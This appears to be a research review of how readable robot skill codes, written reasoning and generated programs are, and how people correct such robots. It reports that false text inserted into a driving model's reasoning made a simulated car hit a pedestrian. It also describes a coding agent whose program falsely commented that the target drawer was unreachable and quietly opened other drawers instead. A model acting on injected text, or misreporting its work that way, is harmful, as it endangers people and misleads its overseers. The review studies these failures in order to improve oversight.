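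ORION had the best agreement, between 74 and 100 percent depending on the situation and the distance. Nguyen and colleagues then inserted a text that ORION had written while braking at every step on an empty road. It shortened the predicted path at 82 percent of the steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling its words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81 percent and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. A text they wrote to make the car speed up made it brake instead.

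ORION's text and its driving usually agree because both respond to the same images. This makes the text useful as a caption, at least in familiar scenes, but it can't explain the driving. Users can't correct the car by editing the text either, because the model doesn't respond to the meaning of a corrected sentence. In scenes with pedestrians, ORION's text mentioned things that weren't there 60 to 72 percent of the time.

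Alpamayo 1.5 gave the opposite result. Its agreement fell as low as 13 percent in one situation, partly because the text still contained instructions to slow down after the car had almost stopped. Yet the car responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, inserting text about a stopped car shortened the predicted path by 0.39 metres over two seconds, and inserting text about speeding up lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the false text about the stopped car stayed in place, the car had travelled 20 metres less than normal after six seconds.

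When text influences a model's actions, false text can make it act dangerously. In a simulator, Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the message that the road was clear. The car, driven by the Alpamayo model, hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it had always stopped without the message. The message had no effect when a parked car blocked the lane. The researchers caution that the simulator looks unlike Alpamayo's training data, which probably makes the model rely more on text than it would on a real road.

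Correcting the reasoning also improved the behaviour of Alpamayo 1.5, unlike that of DeepThinkVLA. When Karnik and colleagues raised the share of correct reasoning from 76 to 90 percent, the collision rate on 300 difficult drives fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent. One possible reason is that Alpamayo 1.5 had extra training to make its actions follow its text. An earlier version without that training responded three to five times less strongly. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepThinkVLA's training was also meant to strengthen the link between text and actions.

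A written subtask therefore needs the same kind of test as a skill code. Heat maps of codes and words, like ORION's agreement scores, can look convincing even when there is no causal link. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) prove that if the reasoning produces the action, each part of the reasoning must be consistent with the next. But consistency doesn't show that the reasoning produced the action, because a model can write perfectly consistent reasoning and compute its action in some other way.

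### When a number is more informative than a sentence

Suppose a robot is told to "put the bowl on the sideboard" and correctly writes "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". The part that moves the arm also receives the original instruction, takes "sideboard" to mean the plate, and puts the bowl there. An inspector who reads the text would find nothing wrong with the robot's understanding and would look for a fault in its movements. CoBoVLA also took "sideboard" to mean the plate, but its step code revealed the error because the word could affect the arm only through that code.

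The sentence is easier to read than the code, but it reports only one of the routes by which the instruction reaches the arm. The code is harder to read and leaves no route out. Foutter and colleagues' definition of faithful reasoning helps to compare designs on this point. For reasoning that consists of a single step $r$, their condition is

$$p\big(a\mid do(r=r'),\,o\big)=p(a\mid r')$$

Once somebody replaces the reasoning with $r'$, the action $a$ may depend only on $r'$, and the observations $o$ can't pull the robot back to its earlier choice. Few robots could meet this standard, since an arm has to see the drawer in order to close it. Actual designs differ in what else the action depends on:

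| Design | What the action depends on, once someone sets the text or code |
|---|---|
| Foutter and colleagues' standard | The text |
| LISA and LADS | The code and the observations |
| VLM2VLA | The written subtask, the written motion plan and the observations |
| DeepThinkVLA | The written reasoning, the observations and the instruction |

VLM2VLA shows that words can also be the only route. *Actions as Language* (2025), which introduced it, describes a model that writes a subtask $g$, then a motion plan $m$, then the motor commands $a$, all as text:

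$$p(a,m,g\mid o,L)=p(g\mid o,L)\;p(m\mid g,o)\;p(a\mid m,g,o)$$

The instruction $L$ appears only in the first factor. If such a model substitutes a plate for the sideboard, the error has to be in the subtask, where anyone can read it. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) uses a similar division, in which the low-level policy receives the observations and a command from the level above. Developers can therefore have both readable words and a single route from instruction to action.

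Words still have two disadvantages in that role. People can phrase a subtask in countless ways, and a policy may respond differently to "pick up the plate" and "grab the plate", so nobody can test every input. With only 20 codes, a person can test each one in a range of scenes. Words also have ordinary meanings, which may not match their effect on the policy. ORION reacted strongly to "depicts", which has nothing to do with braking. A code has no prior meaning, so someone who found that code 7 made a car brake would label it "brake".

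Keeping the instruction as a second input may also explain why written subtasks sometimes add little. The model in *PDRVLA* (2026) writes its own subtask and appends it to the instruction. Adding the subtask raised the model's success rate on LIBERO-Plus from 89.93 to 90.23 percent, but lowered it when the lighting, the background or the wording of the instruction changed.

### From an instruction to a program

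In SayCan, a language model could only choose from a fixed set of trained skills, as *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) recounts. Code as Policies instead let the model write a new program for each task from functions for perception and movement. The weakness of these early programs, as *Weights or Skills?* (2026) notes, is that the model wrote them once and got no feedback on the results. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, tried out its programs, revised them and stored the ones that worked in a library. ASPIRE brought this approach to robot arms. It records what happens at each call in a program, searches among several candidate programs, and keeps tested code for later tasks.

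*Encore* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) includes two complete programs, so readers can trace a decision through to the robot arm. A coding agent receives an instruction and recordings of a few human demonstrations, then writes a program, tests it in simulation and revises it. The finished program runs without the agent. In one task from LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects and rewritten instructions, the robot has to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, but the demonstrations show only the middle drawer.

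The program converts a depth image into a point cloud, finds the front of the cabinet and the handles that stick out from it, and picks the lowest handle. It then tilts the open gripper 20 degrees below horizontal, rests the fingertips on top of the handle, and sends the arm towards a target 28 centimetres outwards and 9 centimetres down. It takes another image and pulls again if the drawer has come out by less than 12 centimetres. A reader can find all these numbers and conditions in the text before the robot moves, which is more detail than any skill code offers.

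The calls still leave out some of what matters. The handle stops the fingertips before they reach the target 9 centimetres down. The low target works because the motion controller keeps pressing towards it, which holds the fingers on the handle while the arm pulls. A reader couldn't infer this from the call `move` without knowing how the controller behaves when something blocks the arm.

Other calls run neural networks whose workings the program text doesn't show. Encore's programs can use one network to outline an object that matches a description and another to answer a question about an image. The program for turning a cup upside down checks its result by querying a vision-language model about whether the cup is inverted. A reader sees the question and the answer but not the reason for the answer. Kang and colleagues write that the finished programs make no model calls, but this can only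 mean that the programs don't call the coding agent.

An agent that had no demonstrations wrote the second printed program, which is for the same drawer. After 33 versions, the agent had concluded that the gripper could not engage the bottom handle, so its final program opens the middle drawer and then the top one. This program failed in all 50 test episodes, whereas the first program succeeded in all 50.

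The failed program opens with a false comment that the bottom handle is out of reach. The line `REACHABLE_BANDS = (1, 2)`, which does affect what the arm does, leaves out the bottom handle, number 0. Someone who had asked for the bottom drawer could have rejected the program from that line alone, without running it, but someone who trusted the comment would have been misled about the robot. Comments and function names, like the names people give to skill codes, have no effect on the arm, and only a test can show whether they are true.

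### Can people read, audit or edit a learned network?

Kang and colleagues contrast their programs with methods that train a policy on a few demonstrations, which they write produce "a network whose behavior cannot be read, audited, or edited". They don't discuss networks with a codebook, for which the three parts of this claim don't hold equally.

People can read which skill such a network has chosen, such as LISA's code 14 for closing the drawer. They can also audit those choices, as Arora and colleagues did with CoBoVLA's failures. But in both systems, the movement under a code remains unreadable in the way Kang and colleagues describe.

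The claim about editing is closest to the truth. A person can replace one code with another but can't adjust what a code does without training the model further. In Encore's drawer program, by contrast, a person could change the tilt from 20 to 25 degrees and see the result.

Networks can also be edited directly. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026), language models repair robot networks by changing their weights. One recipe alters the vectors for 65 word fragments and lists which vector each one moves towards and by how much. In principle, a similar edit to CoBoVLA's step coder could move "sideboard" closer to "cabinet". A person can read the list of changes but would still need to test their effects on other sentences.

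Programs and codebook agents are both readable at the upper levels but not at the lower ones. A codebook agent is readable only down to the choice of skill. Encore is readable further down, to the geometry of the grasp, but its motion controller and perception networks are not readable.

On LIBERO-PRO, Encore's programs were successful as well as readable. They completed the task in 96.3 percent of 3,000 episodes, compared with 89.3 percent for ASPIRE with the same language model. Published success rates for π0.5 are 25 percent when objects are moved and 1 percent when instructions are rewritten. The comparison with π0.5 is uneven, since Encore's agent could practise each task from 15 starting positions and wrote a separate program for it, which typically took half an hour. A household robot can't take that long over every request. Programs also have trouble with fine contact. Encore never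 succeeded on six tasks of this kind, such as plugging in a charger or inserting a key.

### Long programs and large libraries

A program is easy to audit only if someone has time to read it. The failed drawer program is about 130 lines long, so the 60 programs for the altered LIBERO-PRO tasks would total nearly 8,000 lines if the others are of similar length. LISA's codebook for the simulated arm has 20 entries. Each entry takes many runs to understand, but a person can keep the whole list in mind.

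Judging the lines also takes expertise. The failed drawer program counts a handle as caught if the gripper's fingers are between 8 and 35 millimetres apart and meet enough resistance. The rule is easy to read, but a reader would have to know the size of the handles to tell whether it was right. In a program for a thicker object, the same rule would count every good grasp as a miss.

Skill libraries are also hard to inspect because skills call one another. *SkillComposer* (2026) looks for sequences of calls that recur in a robot's earlier programs and turns them into new skills, which later skills can contain. If skills are nested four levels deep and each calls three at the level below, an auditor has to read up to 40 functions to understand the top one. Editing a shared function, such as the one that finds objects, may also change the behaviour of every skill that depends on it, even though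 the text of those skills stays the same.

The skill files of current software agents combine words and program text. A file typically contains a description of when to use the skill, instructions in ordinary language, and sometimes scripts. If a user asks an agent to prepare an invoice, the agent's log can show that it opened the invoice skill, and the file lists the steps it should take. The computer runs a script exactly as written, but the language model may skip or reinterpret a written instruction, much as DeepThinkVLA's arm can depart from its text, so an auditor has to compare the file with the agent's actual commands.

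Developers have responded to large skill libraries mainly with tests. In *Skeptic* (2026), which builds on ASPIRE, a new skill enters the library only if the program it comes from has completed its task and an independent check has reproduced the result. *RESET* (2026) freezes each program after practice in simulation and runs the same code on the real robot, so people can trace a failure to a particular step. In Encore, when Kang and colleagues removed the stage in which the agent runs and checks its program, successes on nine tasks fell from 440 to 117 out of 450, although the untested programs were just as readable as the tested ones.

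## Whether people inspect and correct agents better

Readable skills help only if people use them, for example to stop a robot before it makes a mistake, work out why it failed or change what it does next. The best evidence that people can do this is for correction, and it comes from robots whose skills are phrases rather than codes.

### Replacing a phrase while the robot moves

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) puts a layer of short phrases between the task and the motor commands. Given "close pistachio jar" and a camera image, the model first generates a phrase such as "move arm forward", then computes the movement from the phrase, the image and the task. A person who sees the robot going wrong presses a key and types another phrase, such as "move arm left". The model follows it until the person changes it or hands back control. The interface can also display the robot's current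 phrase, so the person knows what the robot was about to do.

Working alone, the robot succeeded in 40 percent of 80 trials across eight kitchen tasks. When a person corrected its phrases, its success rate was nearly perfect. The part of the model that turns phrases into movement could therefore do most of these tasks, and the main weakness was in choosing the right phrase.

Some of the gain lasted after the person stopped correcting the robot. Belkhale and colleagues collected 30 successful episodes with corrections for each task, 240 in all, and used them to train only the robot's choice of phrase. The robot then succeeded in 63 percent of trials without help. When they also trained it on the movements from those episodes, it succeeded in only about 49 percent. They suspect that the robot's own movements were worse training examples than an expert's.

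For comparison, people corrected RT-2, a similar model without the phrase layer, by taking over the arm with virtual-reality controls. After training on the same number of episodes, RT-2's success fell from 25 to 13 percent. That is ten fewer successes in 80 trials, which is close to what chance could produce. Belkhale and colleagues attribute the drop partly to having little data and only one round of correction. The result is weak evidence that taking over the arm does harm, and better evidence that phrases are an efficient way to teach a robot. It doesn't show that reading the robot's phrases helped anyone, because the study didn't include people who corrected the robot without seeing them.

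The phrases did help the researchers diagnose one fault. After the training, the robot became worse at putting an oatmeal packet in a bowl. It usually grasped the packet but then kept predicting "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues could see from this phrase where the robot was stuck, and they suggest teaching it "move arm up" next. The phrases didn't help when the movement itself was wrong. If a person typed "move arm left" to bring the packet over the bowl and the arm overshot, correcting it could take longer than steering by hand. This problem was rare on familiar tasks.

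### Spoken corrections

*Yell At Your Robot* (2024) describes a two-armed robot that people correct by speaking. A high-level policy chooses a command every four seconds, such as "pick up the sponge", and a low-level policy carries it out. A user can say "stop" and give a different command, such as "move to the left". The system saves the new command with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption, and later trains the high-level policy on these recordings, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research.

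| Task | Spoken corrections | Gain while a person corrects | Gain afterwards, without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing three objects in a bag | 2,028 | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Preparing trail mix | 292 | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Cleaning a plate | 348 | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

Each range covers the stages of a task, such as getting one, two or three objects into the bag. Before the corrections, the robot never packed all three objects, and afterwards it did so on its own in at least 20 percent of trials. With 20 trials per test, a gain of 15 points means only three more successful trials, so some of these gains could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain a gain on all three tasks.

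The trained robot began to correct itself, for example by choosing "open the gripper wider" before retrying a grasp. But it was far from perfect even when a person chose the commands, and *Yell At Your Robot* reports that the low-level policy limits further improvement.

The low-level policy receives the images and the current command but not the overall task, so a command serves the same purpose as a skill code. When a fixed script issued the best sequence of commands from earlier runs, the robot did up to 30 points worse than with its original high-level policy, because the script couldn't react to mistakes. This supports the suspicion that LISA's hand-made plans did poorly partly because they were fixed in advance.

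### Corrections without retraining

More recent methods try to correct a robot without changing its network. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds a matching push to the robot's own motor commands. The system can then repeat the push in later attempts without the person.

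The researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, which made the VLA π0.5 miss its grasps. In each of two conditions with familiar objects, it succeeded in 10 of 30 pick-and-place trials. With one correction for each failing run of ten trials, it succeeded in all 30. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. The robot never folded a shirt or stacked boxes, with or without a correction, because a corrective push can't supply a missing step.

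Repeating a correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues write the change in the success rate as

$$\Delta=p\,\rho-(1-p)\,\beta$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that fail without the correction, $\rho$ is the chance that the correction rescues one of these, and $\beta$ is the chance that it ruins one of the others. In simulation, the robot failed to put a mug in a microwave and close the door in 9 of 50 attempts. With the same correction in all 50, it recovered 5 of the failures but lost 8 of the 41 successes, so the success rate fell by 6 points. A person who steps in only when a mistake is coming would avoid most of these losses, and readable skills might make it easier to tell when that is.

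Across all the simulated tasks, Kwon and colleagues replayed corrections only after failures. The robot recovered from 65 of 139 failures on tasks it was trained on and 33 of 328 on new ones. They didn't test how many it would have recovered from by trying again without a correction.

Much of the improvement after a correction can come from simply trying again. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran failed episodes of five VLAs from the same starting positions. For some reruns, they added a correction that a vision-language model had written after seeing the failure. For others, they reversed the correction's content, for example by changing the direction or the part of the object to grasp.

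| Models | Failures | New random seed only | Accurate correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The corrected runs kept the original seed, which may partly explain why they did worse than fresh attempts. But runs with accurate and reversed corrections shared that seed, and for all five models the difference in their results was small enough to be due to chance, so the robots made little use of the content of the corrections.

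Park and colleagues suspect the training data are responsible, because robot recordings usually have one instruction for the whole episode. They retrained the models with descriptions of the movement in each segment. In about 84 percent of episodes, the robots then moved in the direction named in the correction, compared with 53 percent for the original models and 50 percent expected by chance. However, their success rate did not consistently improve.

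This may be why corrections worked in RT-H and on the two-armed robot, where the part that moves the arm had learned from many short commands. Agents with skill codes similarly have low-level policies that learn what to do under each code, so they should respond when a person changes the code. The new movement may still fail to complete the task.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieRecover*, turn corrections into rules that a robot can use again. For each task, a person takes over the arm five to eight times and gives a reason, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model then writes a short program that assigns a cost to possible movements:

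$$C=C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\,C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate $C_{\text{gate}}$ is 1 when the rule applies (here, when the mug is close to the plate) and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{correction}}$ rises as the mug tilts. $C_{\text{task}}$ penalises movements that don't advance the task, with a weight of $\lambda$. The robot generates several possible movements, and the system chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost.

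On real robots, the average progress through tasks was 61.0 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method. The rules kept working without the person and carried over to new object positions and scenes. A person who can read program text could also check when a rule applies. But a rule can only choose among movements that the robot proposes, so it can't help if every proposed movement tilts the mug.

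### Which correction fixes which fault

With an agent that uses skill codes, a person can change four different things, and each change fixes a different fault.

| Change | What it can fix | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another code | A wrong choice in the current episode | The agent's choice next time |
| Rename a code | A person's mistaken idea of what the code does | Everything the agent does |
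| Retrain the skill predictor | A wrong choice that the agent keeps making | The movement under each code |
| Retrain the skill itself | A bad movement | The choice of code |

Choosing another code works only if the codebook contains the right behaviour. Kwon and colleagues sorted the instructions that two VLAs had failed to follow, all from tasks outside their training. About half of the failures were misunderstandings of phrases such as "the middle bowl", which the robot took to mean the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle one in the row. In nearly another quarter, the robot went for the wrong kind of object. A person could correct either mistake by choosing a different skill if the agent had one for the right bowl or object. CoBoVLA's step codes distinguish the bowl from the wine bottle, but its ten training tasks did not require it to learn a code for the middle bowl.

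Renaming a code changes only how people understand it, but it can prevent later mistakes. If the code that people call "turn faucet right" also catches the drawer, people with a better name for it would know not to use it just after closing the drawer. In RT-H, by contrast, the phrase is an input to the model, so changing "move arm left" to "approach the bowl" could change the movement.

Retraining the skill predictor makes a correction last. RT-H and the two-armed robot needed recordings of corrected episodes for this, but CoBoVLA's language stage learns from text alone. Training takes about five minutes for the step coder and an hour for the codebook of step codes. Arora and colleagues write that a developer can update either one without retraining the planner or the actor. This is clearly true of the step coder, which learns to output the existing codes. But a new codebook might give "put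 the bowl on the plate" a different combination of numbers, which the planner would not recognise or would mistake for another task. The developer would have to keep the old combinations or retrain the planner too. After either change, it would be wise to rerun all the paraphrases, since new training sentences that fix "sideboard" could cause errors with other words.

More text will not fix a bad movement. To stop CoBoVLA from pushing the open drawer shut on its way to the bowl, a developer would need demonstrations of reaching for the bowl with the drawer open. The complete system trains in about 8.5 hours on a laptop, so recording those demonstrations would probably take more effort than training.

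The best correction depends on why the robot failed. In *RoboFAC* (2025), a model watched a real robot fail and wrote corrections for it. After four rounds, corrections about the movement raised the success rate from 47.5 to 61.25 percent, while corrections about the task raised it only to 50 percent. The robot had already trained on these tasks, and most of its remaining faults were in the movement. More than half of CoBoVLA's failures on LIBERO-Para were misunderstandings, so corrections about the task might well help more there.

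### Predicting, diagnosing and choosing a repair

Measuring whether people understand a robot is harder than measuring whether it improves after a correction. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) describes one way to measure understanding. The study simulated 30 failures by combining five objects with six causes, and each cause had one remedy. Participants first saw six failures without explanations and had to name the cause and suggest a solution for each. They then saw twelve more, with or without explanations depending on their group.

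The group without explanations matters because participants learned their score after every failure in the second stage, so they could improve through practice alone. Someone guessing among the six causes would get about two of the twelve right. The explanations were written by hand, so they could be accurate every time. An experiment like this can show how much a correct explanation helps, but a robot's own record of its skills may be misleading.

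*Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (2021) uses a similar test, with 16 failures before the explanations and 16 different ones after. It scores the choice of cause separately from the choice of remedy. Separate scores would be useful for skill codes because a person might see from the code that a robot had mistaken the cabinet for the plate, yet try to fix this by recording new demonstrations instead of adding sentences to the text data.

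Such a test also needs a suitable mix of failures. A participant who attributed every CoBoVLA failure on LIBERO-Para to a misunderstanding would be right about 60 percent of the time without looking at the codes. The same answer would always be wrong for CoBoVLA's failures with the original instructions.

Other studies measure how people feel about the robot. In an online study for *REX* (2024), participants rated their trust and satisfaction when a robot either did nothing about a problem or repaired it and gave one of several explanations. Some participants wrote that the explanation helped them see the repair as deliberate rather than a malfunction. That may make a robot more pleasant to work with, but a deliberate repair can still be the wrong one, and people who trust a robot more may check it less. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*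 (2023) measures both performance and satisfaction over four rounds with a failing robot, which is a better way to find out whether people get better at helping the robot or only like it more.

Readable programs raise the same problem. *SkillComposer* had 12 people aged 23 to 67 program a simulated robot that prepares meals and feeds a person. Each participant used both the full system, which builds up a library of skills, and an ordinary coding model with an identical interface. Participants then said how meaningful they found the learned skills. Their answers can show whether a skill made sense to them, but asking them to predict what it would do in a new scene would test their understanding better.

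People can also inspect a skill before the robot moves. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023), an interface shows the next skill and the point where the robot plans to use it. A trainer marks each choice as good or bad, and the robot may act only once the trainer is confident in its decisions. In one example, the robot correctly chose to pick up a broom, but the trainer rejected the plan because the point was too far from the handle. The trainer could not have caught this mistake from the skill's name alone or from a code such as 14.

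Any benefit from readable skills should be measured against what people can see for themselves. Kwon and colleagues judged the direction, size and timing of a fault from video, without a skill record. GPT-5 mini was shown the same failures and recovered none of them in up to ten attempts. But Kwon and colleagues wrote the corrections themselves, and other people may find this harder. When Belkhale and colleagues had people label RT-H's training recordings, the labelers often misjudged the direction of movement because of the camera angle, and they put the boundaries between skills in the wrong places, so the researchers generated the labels from the robot's position data instead. A record of skills may therefore help most with movements that are hard to judge on video.

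### Learned codes

There appears to be no published study in which people use learned skill codes to predict, diagnose or correct an agent. Researchers name these codes themselves, knowing the tasks and how the agent works. Garg and colleagues interpreted LISA's codes, and *Interpretable Robotic Manipulation from Language* (2024) does much the same with another robot. In the 2024 paper, code 4 occurs with "open drawer", "meat off grill" and "slide block", and the paper suggests that it stands for grabbing an object. Another reader might have called it "reach for an object", which fits the same three tasks. If several people named the code independently, how closely their answers agreed would show how clear its meaning is.

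The closest studies concern different interfaces. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) includes user studies in which people insert discrete symbols into the model's output to steer a real robot as it closes a drawer or swaps sponges. But these symbols stand for motor commands, such as a velocity in one direction, and a person who wants the arm to go left doesn't have to learn what they mean. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections to change a simulated robot's behavior, for example to make it keep coffee away from electronics. The robot learned the intended preference by the end, but this doesn't show that the participants understood what had changed inside it.

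Results for skills described in words may not carry over to codes. Anyone can type "move arm left" without training, but a person needs a list of names to use code 14, and some of those names may be wrong. RT-H accepted phrases that were unusual for the task, such as one telling it to move away from a jar it was supposed to close. A person choosing from 20 codes can't ask for a skill outside that set.

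The robots also learned better from words than from arbitrary numbers. RT-H did much worse when Belkhale and colleagues replaced each of its phrases with an arbitrary number, and the two-armed robot also did worse when numbers replaced its 1,054 commands. *Yell At Your Robot* suggests that words help because similar commands have similar meanings, so learning when to "move lower" may also help with "lower the gripper". But arbitrary numbers should be harder to learn from than learned codes, which come from the movements themselves. When the numbers in RT-H stood for clusters of similar actions, the robot did only slightly worse on average than with phrases, and it did better on the two hardest tasks, opening and closing the pistachio jar.

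Codes may also have an advantage for the person making the correction, because the original task can't influence how LISA, LADS or CoBoVLA carries it out. The part of RT-H that moves the arm receives the original task along with the new phrase, so the task can affect how it carries out the correction.

CoBoVLA's failures on LIBERO-Para would be good material for a first study. Participants would predict where the arm was going, name the fault and choose a repair, and the researchers could then carry out each repair to see whether the robot succeeded. One group could see only the video, a second could also see the codes with their names, a third could see a written subtask instead of the codes, and a fourth could see the codes with the names shuffled. If the fourth group did as well as the second, any benefit from the codes would not come from their names.
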